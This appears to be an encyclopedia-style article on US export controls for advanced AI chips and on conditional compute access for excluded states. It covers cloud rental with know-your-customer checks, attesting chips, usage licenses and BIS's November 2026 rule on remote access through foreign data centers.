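# Cloud access and attested use as conditional compute access for excluded states

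## Who is excluded, and what conditional access means

Conditional compute access means supplying computing power for artificial intelligence on terms that limit who uses it or for what. A provider or a government can refuse a customer or cut off the supply later. The subject has developed around American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and to companies from every country under a US arms embargo since November 2023. Several proposals would still give these companies some computing power. They might rent it over a network from a provider that checks who they are, buy chips that can prove how they are used, or hold a license that lasts only while they keep certain safety commitments. Some critics would instead sell the chips without such conditions, and others would ban renting as well.

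In this field, "compute" means computing power, either as a speed (operations per second) or as an amount (total operations). A chip owner has the speed for as long as the hardware lasts, while a renter buys an amount.

### Why developers want the chips, and what a renter gets

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, describes how AI models are trained. A developer first designs the model and writes it as code, but its outputs are meaningless until it is trained. Training runs large quantities of data through the model while an algorithm adjusts the model weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. For the most advanced models, this takes large clusters of advanced chips. Leading developers had increased the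 compute and data behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude over the previous decade, and they planned clusters many times larger still by 2030. A finished model also needs chips, because every answer it gives requires further computation.

US rules grade chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the bit length of the numbers involved (National Law Review, 2026). The doubling counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Because TPP includes bit length, doubling a chip's speed by halving the precision of its numbers does not raise its TPP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center chip, has a TPP of 15,832, or about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. "Aggregate TPP" is the sum over many chips, so a server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656.

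The export controls, as BIS revised them in 2023, cover chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). The H100 has more than three times that. The controls also cover some slower chips that have high performance for their area. BIS added that test to stop buyers from combining many small chips to get restricted levels of computing power. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) pointed out in 2023 that Chinese firms might still reach similar aggregate performance by buying or renting chips below the threshold, though this would use more electricity and require more data traffic between machines.

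Remote access, sold as infrastructure as a service, means using chips in someone else's data center over a network. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the user typically rents the capacity and receives no hardware, software or technology from the provider. Suppose a company rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. It could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations at peak speed, though fewer in practice, and then the chips would go to another customer. A company that owned the chips could keep using them, and could also resell them, move them, or give them to an army.

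A renter can keep the weights of a model it trains after the rental ends, and they are the same weights it would get by training on its own chips. BIS called weights valuable intellectual property in the 2025 rule, because model designs and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse engineer than new weights are to train. The weights are a file, and anyone who has it can run the model on any hardware with enough capacity.

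### Excluded states

An excluded state is a country whose companies may not freely buy advanced US AI chips. In US rules, that means Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, the "U.S. Arms Embargoed Countries". According to a note in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official table of country groups, the D:5 entries come from the State Department's arms embargoes, and the State Department's version prevails where the two differ. BIS did not draw up the list with AI in mind, so its more than twenty members differ widely. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti, Somalia and the Central African Republic. Nearly all proposals for conditional access are about China, so China is the excluded state in most of the debate.

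Exclusion applies to companies as well as territories. A firm is excluded if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is excluded too. Some exporters began to doubt this after the government dropped a later, overlapping rule in 2025. BIS confirmed in guidance of May 31, 2026 that the license requirement still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

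The exclusion works through licensing. An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item abroad or transfer it there, and BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant shows why its case is an exception. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. The choice between the two also affects whether exporters apply. When BIS relaxed the policy for certain chips in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it expected the change alone to add about 100 applications a year.

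### Three forms of conditional access

The proposals differ first of all in where the chip sits, and much of the rest follows from that.

| | Remote compute with identity checks | Chips that attest to their use | Usage licenses tied to safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chip | The cloud provider | The user, or a data center in the user's country | Provider or user, depending on the license |
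| Who can see the work | The provider sees the customer, the amount and the timing, but often not the content | A verifier sees which device is running and which software it loaded | Whoever the terms name, through reports, logs or inspections |
| What the supplier can withdraw | All further computing time, at once | Future shipments and support; the chip's operation only if it needs renewed authorization | The permission; the compute itself only if a provider or the chip enforces the terms |
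| What the user keeps | Downloaded weights, results and experience | The same, and the chip | The same, and the chip if it holds one, within whatever limits the license sets |

Remote compute depends on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a supplier must establish who its customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. The provider has the machines in its own building and can shut a customer out in minutes, but it has a limited view of the customer's work. It knows how many chips the customer used and for how long, which may be enough to tell a large training run from a small experiment, but a job's purpose is harder to infer from billing records. Customers with secrets to protect may want the provider to see even less, which they can achieve with confidential computing, where a workload runs in a protected part of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot read.

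Attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the device and the software it loaded, would let the chip itself be located in the excluded state. The supplier would give up physical control in exchange for this evidence. The evidence's value depends on how much the software reveals about its purpose, since the same training program can produce a model for hospitals or for an air force. It also depends on what happens when the evidence is bad or stops coming. If the chip keeps working, the supplier has learned of a breach but can respond only by withholding the next shipment. A chip that needs periodic authorization gives the supplier something closer to a cloud provider's off switch, but the buyer must accept hardware that a foreign party can disable.

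A usage license is permission to use compute that states the allowed uses or amounts and can lapse or be withdrawn. Unlike an export license, which governs the shipment of a chip, it governs the computing done on the chip afterwards. The safety commitments might include testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it or keeping training runs under an agreed size. Because the license is a legal arrangement and can't control a machine by itself, in practice it would be enforced through rented compute or attesting chips.

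US practice already includes something partly similar. According to the law firm Fenwick, the export licenses that BIS made available for some chips in January 2026 require exporters to verify that neither the recipient nor anyone renting the chips from it will pass model weights trained on them to end users not disclosed to BIS. This condition applies to the product of the computing, which is the one thing a user keeps under every arrangement in the table. But the license terms concern supply, security and forbidden users, and do not make access depend on how safely the buyer develops its models.

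### The legal background

American law treated renting computers differently from selling them long before AI chips were rented in large numbers. In October 2008 BIS was asked by letter whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it administers, covered grid and cloud computing. BIS (2009) answered in an advisory opinion of January 13, 2009 that supplying computing capacity fell outside the regulations, since the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore had no duty to ask a customer's nationality, and it did not become an exporter when a customer sent the results of its computing abroad.

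Under the opinion, sending controlled software or nonpublic manuals to the customer would still be an export. A provider also needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability. Treasury sanctions could apply separately.

A provider's ability to see how its cloud was used already mattered in 2009. By the inquirer's account, the provider could not see the customer's application, and it could not tell which machines a given user had reached because the work was spread over many of them. BIS accepted the second point. One of its license exceptions barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using certain exported computers, even remotely, and BIS held that the bar did not apply to a cloud in which nobody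 could distinguish access to individual systems. The letter dealt with facts from 2008, and BIS warned that different facts might bring different obligations. A cluster of identical AI chips reserved for one large customer is very different from the loose pools of machines in the letter.

The opinion nevertheless became the standard reading for the whole cloud industry. BIS (2014) reaffirmed it in an opinion on software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. The original opinion and its successors of 2011 and 2014 were still on the BIS website in June 2026. By then, the Commerce Department had begun to treat remote access to some AI models as a controlled release, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found at odds with all three opinions.

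On October 7, 2022, BIS imposed its first controls on advanced AI chips for China and the equipment for making them. The stated aim was to keep military and intelligence services from developing advanced weapons modeling and AI. The controls followed the logic of 2009 and applied to the physical movement of chips. As CSET observed the following year, they did not stop a Chinese cloud company from equipping a data center in Virginia, because chips that stay in the United States are not exports. CSET saw only one legal basis for controlling rental in the existing regulations, the rules on what "U.S. persons" may knowingly support. It advised against using those rules for a general ban on cloud services to China, because providers did not have to collect the information needed to make such a ban work and foreign competitors could avoid it by taking Americans off their China sales teams.

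A year later, BIS (2023) widened the controls from China to the rest of Group D:5, effective November 17, 2023, and set a presumption of denial for those destinations. It also added a headquarters test, which required a license for chips going anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a Group D:5 country. Chinese firms had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, according to press reports that BIS found credible. The new wording covered chips "for an entity" from an excluded state, but it did not expressly settle whether a chip in a Malaysian data center was "for" the Chinese company that rented it. Many in the industry assumed it was not. In November 2026, BIS claimed that the wording had always covered a data center's main customer.

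In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the *Framework* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to export advanced chips to any destination, with terms that varied by group of countries, and it added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Two days before the compliance deadline of May 15, 2025, the Trump administration dropped the rule after complaints from chipmakers and from the countries it would have limited, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The head of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but it was not formally repealed until November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The controls of 2022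 and 2023 stayed in force throughout. BIS also warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to cloud providers that train models for companies from excluded states was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. The warning put exporters on notice but did not require a license for rental as such.

In January 2026 BIS began reviewing exports to China of certain chips under 21,000 TPP, including the Nvidia H200, case by case instead of with a presumption of denial. In November 2026 it issued an interim final rule requiring exporters to get a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data center abroad that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from excluded states.

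## The case for renting compute instead of selling chips

The November 2026 rule required licenses for large rentals through foreign data centers. Fifteen months earlier, several American analysts had recommended rental as the best way to supply China. In August 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from selling the H20, a chip designed for China. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) responded to that deal by proposing that American cloud companies keep the chips and sell China the computing power. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, republished the commentary. In *Sharper* (2025), CNAS credited it and two other commentaries to Geoffrey Gertz, Janet Egan, Liza Tobin, Lennart Heim and Matt Pottinger, without specifying who wrote which.

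Egan and Heim had worked on the idea two years before, when she was at the Harvard Kennedy School and he was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) described how cloud companies could check their largest customers. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to BIS that December, applied the scheme to export controls.

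### The arguments for renting

A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, but a chip seller cannot cut off a customer who already has the chips. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, published in September 2025, argued that AI chips are more like generators than utility companies. A generator's maker cannot control what the owner runs on it, while a utility controls the supply and price of electricity. A cloud provider is closer to a utility, since its customers depend on it for every hour of computing. For Heim and Egan, the ability to cut off access meant that the US government did not have to decide in 2023 which future models would be too dangerous for China to train. It could let Chinese companies rent chips and stop them when a serious risk appeared. They expected American developers to reach each new generation of models first and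 to report their safety tests to the government, as an executive order of October 2023 required. The plan works only if those reports give warning before a Chinese customer trains a comparable model. After that, cutting off access only stops the customer from using the rented chips for something else.

Providers also know how much computing each customer buys, because they bill by the chip-hour. Multiplying chip-hours by the chip's speed gives the most a customer could have computed, and the count is fairly accurate because customers rarely share an AI chip. A chip seller can't track use this way. Egan and Heim pointed out that a few advanced chips at one Chinese company would not matter much strategically, but someone in China could combine many small purchases into a large cluster without the United States seeing it. Providers can learn less from billing records about any single project.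 Egan and Heim estimated that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of its final training run, so a large bill may cover many experiments as well as the finished model.

Rental controls can also target particular users. The chip controls of 2022 applied to every buyer in China, including those with harmless commercial uses, and Foreign Policy's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023) criticized them as too blunt to be effective over the long term. A cloud provider could instead serve an online retailer and refuse a company with military ties. RAND added that renters would find it much harder than chip owners to pass their access on to others. The government has far fewer ways to control how chips are used once they are in China. Egan told an interviewer in January 2026 that preventing military use of advanced chips was "virtually impossible", according to TaiwanPlus'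 *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026).

RAND saw each renewal of a rental contract as a chance to negotiate, whereas a chip buyer comes back only every three or four years. This advantage depends on the length of the contract. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026, Carnegie Endowment) reports that much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. Such customers would negotiate less often than a chip buyer. A government that wanted leverage from renewals would have to insist on short contracts.

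Finally, American companies would earn money twice if the cloud company is also American, since the chipmaker sells it the chips and it then collects rent for years. When a Malaysian or Japanese firm owns the data center, Nvidia still gets paid for the chips but the rent stays abroad. Egan and Heim also saw a strategic benefit, because developers who rent American machines come to rely on American software and have less reason to build their own. Just Security doubted that this reliance would last among chip buyers, given that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved much of their work off Nvidia's chips. It still favored renting, where the supplier's influence comes from controlling the machines.

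### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

In May 2023, CSET advised against a general ban on cloud services to China. A main reason was that providers knew little about their customers. They had no duty to ask, and BIS could penalize a provider only if it discovered afterwards that the provider had known. No other country had an equivalent of the "U.S. persons" rules, so American firms would have carried a disproportionate share of the burden. CSET also thought that Chinese data rules gave companies a reason to train their models at home, though it expected more of them to train abroad if the gap between Chinese and foreign chips widened. Several large firms have since done so. CSET left open a different recommendation if the government required providers to identify their customers, and it saw cloud access as a possible basis for finer controls than a ban on more kinds of chips.

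Egan and Heim proposed the missing duty to ask, modeled on the rules that banks follow against money laundering. It would apply only to customers who use more than a set amount of compute. In October 2023 they suggested the amount used to train leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. An executive order later that month adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, high enough to exclude existing models, and by December they supported that threshold. They calculated that crossing it in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed and cost about $350 million. The threshold would fall if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute, and could rise if society became better at handling the risks.

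A customer ordering more than the threshold would go through the checks before getting access. The provider would keep a running count of other customers' chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Anyone who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

To pass, a company would supply its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number, and a list of its directors and senior managers. It would also name its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25 percent of it or exercises substantial control, and give each one's nationality, date of birth, home address and a government identification number. The provider would check all this against domestic and foreign official registries. Egan and Heim expected the paperwork to be light, because companies already give their banks most of it. The customer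 would also say in general terms what it wanted the compute for, and the provider would look into anyone the customer sublet it to.

After that, the provider would watch for changes, such as a customer extending its contract far beyond the stated project, or claiming to serve a finished model to users while its usage looked like training. The provider would keep records of the above-threshold compute it supplied and the requests it refused, so that investigators could consult them later.

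The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report any customer that matched one. The suggested criteria included:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a license to receive controlled items
- owners, board members or managers with strong ties to a country of concern
- large data flows to or from such a country
- funding from an unclear source
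- a request for far more compute than developers of the most advanced models normally use

Under the 2023 scheme, a report to the government would not by itself have led to a refusal. A Chinese company that was not on the Entity List would probably have come to the government's attention and still received its compute, while companies on the list would have needed a license for any amount above the threshold. Providers would also have refused customers who failed the identity check, and the government could have ordered them to pause or end service to anyone who broke the rules. Egan and Heim also suggested that if Washington made AI companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, providers could require proof of safe development practices before granting access. The identity check would then work much like a usage license.

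Customers would have an incentive to stay under the threshold. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, people split their deposits, which is called structuring. Heim and Egan wanted providers to compare lists of customers approaching the limit, using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names two companies have in common. They also wanted cloud companies to tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region. A jump in small rentals by Chinese customers might be a sign of structuring, or it might mean that Chinese firms were moving minor jobs to American machines to free their own chips for large training runs. Checks on individual customers would not catch the second case, since each rental could be what it appeared to be.

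The banking precedent also suggests that reporting rules need enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 that year. Egan and Heim therefore recommended meaningful fines, rewards for whistleblowers and a new unit in the Commerce Department. They expected compliance to cost much less than in banking, where they put the cost at $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022, because only a handful of customers would cross the threshold. They worried that strict American checks could drive customers to providers elsewhere, so they wanted partner governments to adopt the same scheme, if necessary under threat of losing access to American chips.

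### The proposed rule of January 2024

BIS proposed a version of these checks on January 29, 2024, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal carried out an order from the last days of the first Trump administration, which had told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers, and it also drew on the AI order of October 2023. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch and Fist, 2024), published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, explained the proposal's main requirements. American providers would have to run a "Customer Identification Program", with procedures for verifying identities and keeping records, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report to the Commerce Department within 15 days of learning of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with dangerous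 cyber abilities. The report would name the customer and give the amount of compute, the expected dates and the security measures protecting the weights.

The proposal covered many more customers than Egan and Heim's scheme, because identity checks would not depend on the amount of compute. But it was vague about which training runs to report. According to Welch and Fist, its only numerical criterion was that the model have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). They thought a compute threshold was the only practical way to identify such a model before it was trained. *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, noted that the Secretary of Commerce would set the technical details later.

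The rule would also have let the department restrict service to a particular customer or a whole country, but only in response to malicious cyber activity. Training a model for an army would not have been grounds for a restriction. Providers would have had up to 180 days to comply, and a restriction would have lapsed after 365 days unless the department extended it.

BIS took comments on the proposed rule until April 29, 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists it in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The November 2026 rule instead worked through licenses for the chips that exporters send to data centers abroad.

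### A rental of 5,000 chips

Suppose a Chinese company not on the Entity List rents 5,000 H100s from an American cloud provider for 90 days to train a model. It would use 10.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $54 million at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023.

A provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without reading its code or data. In 2023 a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate for them, so the provider's sales staff would know who was asking and who was paying. They would also know how the customer wanted the chips connected, which matters because training needs fast links across the whole cluster. Once the work starts, the provider can watch the traffic. Chips that are training a model exchange large amounts of data with one another and little with the outside world. A finished model that serves the public sends a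 steady stream of answers to many different addresses, with less traffic at night. The provider could therefore be fairly sure that a customer was training a model, but it could not tell from these signs whether the model was meant for civilian or military use.

The 2023 scheme would not have required an identity check for this rental under Heim and Egan's December threshold, but it might have under their October proposal. Their figures, scaled down, imply that the company could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 16 percent of the December threshold. A provider that assumed peak speed throughout would count 3.9 × 10²⁵, which is still below the 50 percent warning. With 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in their calculation, the maximum would be about 7.7 × 10²⁵. That would set off the first warning but not the one at 80 percent. In all three cases,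 the rental would appear only in the six-monthly regional total. The October proposal was based on models like GPT-4. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, close to the price of this rental, although the two figures are only roughly comparable.

BIS's November 2026 rule sets a much lower limit, an aggregate TPP of 12 million. The 5,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 79 million, more than six times that limit. An exporter who knew the chips were going to a data center abroad for this customer would need a license to ship them.

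Suppose that on day 60 the government learns that the model is for the Chinese military. The provider can end the rental the same day, and the company loses the last third of its compute. The company keeps any weights it has already copied out and what its engineers have learned, and it can continue on whatever chips it has at home. The 180-day deadline in the 2024 proposal is twice the length of the whole rental, so it would not have helped here. The government needs a procedure that works in days to get the benefit of renting.

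If the company had bought the chips and kept them for three or four years, it could have completed 12 to 16 projects of the same size, and the government could not have stopped any of them. Renting limits the loss to the work finished before the shut-off, though even that may be too much if it produces a single dangerous model.

### What American intelligence could learn

Tan writes that hosting Chinese customers might also help US intelligence agencies learn what Chinese developers can do and how fast they are advancing. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. Providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, but they are technically able to. In 2023, Heim and Egan similarly listed access to intelligence among the things the United States could lose under a broad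 ban.

Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers outside the United States because Washington has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence at home. If so, US intelligence agencies would have the most access to the data centers that Chinese developers are least likely to choose. Customers who still used US data centers could hide the content of their work with confidential computing, although the provider would still know how many chips they used and when.

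Close monitoring could put off other customers too. Welch and Fist asked whether a French AI lab would want its American cloud supplier tracking the models it was developing, when that supplier is often a direct competitor. Tan leaves open whether the intelligence is worth the security risk of serving Chinese developers, but wants Congress to consider that question before restricting access.

### How the advice has changed

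In 2023, Egan and Heim wanted oversight of anyone developing the most advanced models, including Americans, and they were as concerned with public safety as with China. They did not recommend country-wide limits on renting compute, in part because existing models had not yet shown serious national security risks. If models did show such risks, they were prepared to extend the restrictions to Chinese companies that were not on the Entity List.

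By 2025 the debate had moved to whether American companies should sell the chips at all. RAND's commentary kept the identity checks and the shut-off, but it aimed to preserve the American lead in chips permanently, and it presented renting as a substitute for the sales the administration had begun to allow. Egan had also come to defend the chip controls. According to CNAS's summary of Egan (2025), *Global Compute and National Security*, keeping or even expanding the controls could be a major part of preserving American leadership in AI.

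In September 2026, she and Michelle Nie argued for controls on both chips and the equipment that makes them (CNAS 2026). They thought chip controls limit what China can acquire today, while equipment controls would limit what it can produce for years and so provide lasting leverage. A year earlier, Just Security had recommended renting out compute, also to gain lasting leverage. The two approaches could work together, since China would have more reason to rent if it made fewer chips of its own.

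## The case for restricting rented compute as well

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and the House Select Committee on China argue that banning chip sales achieves little if Chinese companies can rent access to the same chips. The controls are meant to limit which models Chinese developers can train, and an army could use a model trained on rented H100s in Malaysia as readily as one trained on smuggled H100s in Shenzhen. A sales ban that still allows rental mainly changes where the chips are and who earns money from them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that required licenses for large foreign rentals in November 2026, calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones.

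RAND argued in 2025 that a provider can cut off a renter. But RAND had American cloud companies in mind, and Chinese companies were already renting from operators in Asia. The US government did not require those operators to identify their customers or to end a contract on request. Someone who accepts RAND's reasons for renting could therefore still support a license requirement for these rentals, because without one the US government gets neither identity checks nor a way to have renters cut off.

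### The rentals reported so far

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers to use advanced Nvidia chips. The newspaper relied on two people with direct knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025). The companies leased capacity from non-Chinese operators. Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI* reports that training abroad had risen steadily since the US government restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025. This timing supports Lawler's argument, since companies rented more once buying became harder. DeepSeek was an exception, having gathered a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans and trained its model in China.

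Press reports give figures for two other rentals. INF Tech, a Chinese AI company, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100) in Indonesia. Tencent rented about 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, through a Japanese provider in a deal worth $1.2 billion. That comes to $80,000 per chip, so Tencent was paying for long-term use of a dedicated cluster.

Trade figures suggest that there were many more such arrangements. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Some of those chips were probably smuggled on to China, so the import figures don't measure how much compute was rented. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia had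 added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies, some of them renting through American firms such as Oracle.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh reports these figures in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The institute published its study in October 2026, a month before the new rule, so the second figure is best read as a forecast of what would have happened without the rule.

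Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all built their latest models on Blackwell chips. This newer claim is harder to use as evidence for restricting rentals. Even if he is right, the companies could have smuggled the chips into China instead of renting them abroad, and a rental control would not stop smuggling.

Some of the best evidence that rentals matter comes from Tencent. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18 that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Alibaba warned only that the rule could affect some of its data center plans abroad. Lau would have had little reason to expect delays if Chinese developers had enough chips at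 home, although a company may have reasons to blame a foreign government for delays.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Lawler sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control cloud access to American technology as well as shipments of it. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its rule in November. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse.

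BIS had supported the bill, which would have expanded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the chip controls. The executive branch eventually went ahead without the bill. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual description for a regulation that BIS issued and will enforce. WilmerHale took the wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue the rule.

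The timing also had a political side. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, amid a controversy over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of diverting chips to China. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, a China official in the Biden White House, said this controversy drove the rule. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the term an executive order now requires US agencies to use for AI.) John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that he said China had exploited for years.

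### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Its main provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a license for anyone who ships advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data center knowing that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from excluded states. The same applies to related software and technology. No license exceptions are available. The requirement still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, however small the American share of the product.

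According to National Law Review, it takes 758 H100s, 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks to exceed the limit of 12 million TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 would have let each customer receive more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP a year, without a license. In guidance from May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s need only about one megawatt.

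The limit applies to the combined speed of the chips, regardless of how long the customer rents them. Renting 1,000 H100s for an afternoon exceeds it, but renting 700 for five years does not.

An operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading one customer's work across several connected data centers. BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", and a digital link between them is enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Customers could also spread their work across unconnected providers, which is harder to detect.

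Law firms differ on how to count compute when several Chinese companies use the same site. WilmerHale describes a total for all the covered companies there, while Katten describes a limit on what one company receives and suggests tracking compute by customer group. If two Chinese start-ups each rented 400 H100s in the same building, they would together have about 12.7 million TPP, and the operator's supplier would need a license on WilmerHale's description but not on Katten's.

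BIS will review applications for the new licenses case by case, while most direct sales to excluded states and their companies remain under a presumption of denial. An exporter thus has a better chance of getting a license for B200s that a Chinese company will rent in Thailand than for the same chips going to China.

A chip seller can avoid the license requirement if it does not know about the Chinese customers, so much of the rule covers what the seller must find out. BIS expects the seller to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers and to be able to hand it over. Those checks must cover whether anyone in an excluded state owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme placed the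 duty to ask on the cloud provider. BIS instead reaches the foreign provider through its chip supplier, which American officials can punish more easily.

The ownership question is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For example, a Beijing start-up might move its headquarters to Singapore and keep its Chinese owners. The data center would have to find out about the owners, but most law firms describe a license requirement that depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes it more broadly, as covering companies that people in excluded states own or control.

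The rule also reaches customers from other countries who train models for companies in excluded states, or supply models to them.

A data center might buy chips for local customers and rent them to a Chinese company two years later. BIS treats this change as a regulated "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips have not moved. The data center's owner or operator must get the license, even if it took no part in the original purchase. Sellers who ship without a license must warn their buyers about this in writing. BIS can also notify a particular company that it needs a license for specified items (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

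A data center that was already supplying a "significant" volume of compute to companies from excluded states must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue doing so. If it continues without one, it faces "future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS did not define "significant", although it seems to have had the 12 million threshold in mind.

Chips that only run a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products and content, do not need a license. BIS considers these systems less of a threat. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, but its terms are narrow. The system must be designed and used exclusively for recommendations, and the definition excludes anything that generates text, images or software. The exporter must tell BIS who the customer is, how much compute it gets and what checks the exporter made. Katten found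 that BIS's introduction to the rule contradicts the exemption, since it gives data centers serving such systems 90 days to continue and then requires a license. The firm advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it.

Shipments of advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need a license whatever their use, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion is higher there. BIS will consider each country's own export controls and its cooperation with American officials. A recipient with a US headquarters or US parent is exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, so Microsoft can equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption applies only to this part of the rule, so Microsoft's suppliers would still need a license under section 744.24 if the data center served large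 Chinese customers. The Commerce Department can add more countries, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Holland & Knight also lists a new license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved companies.

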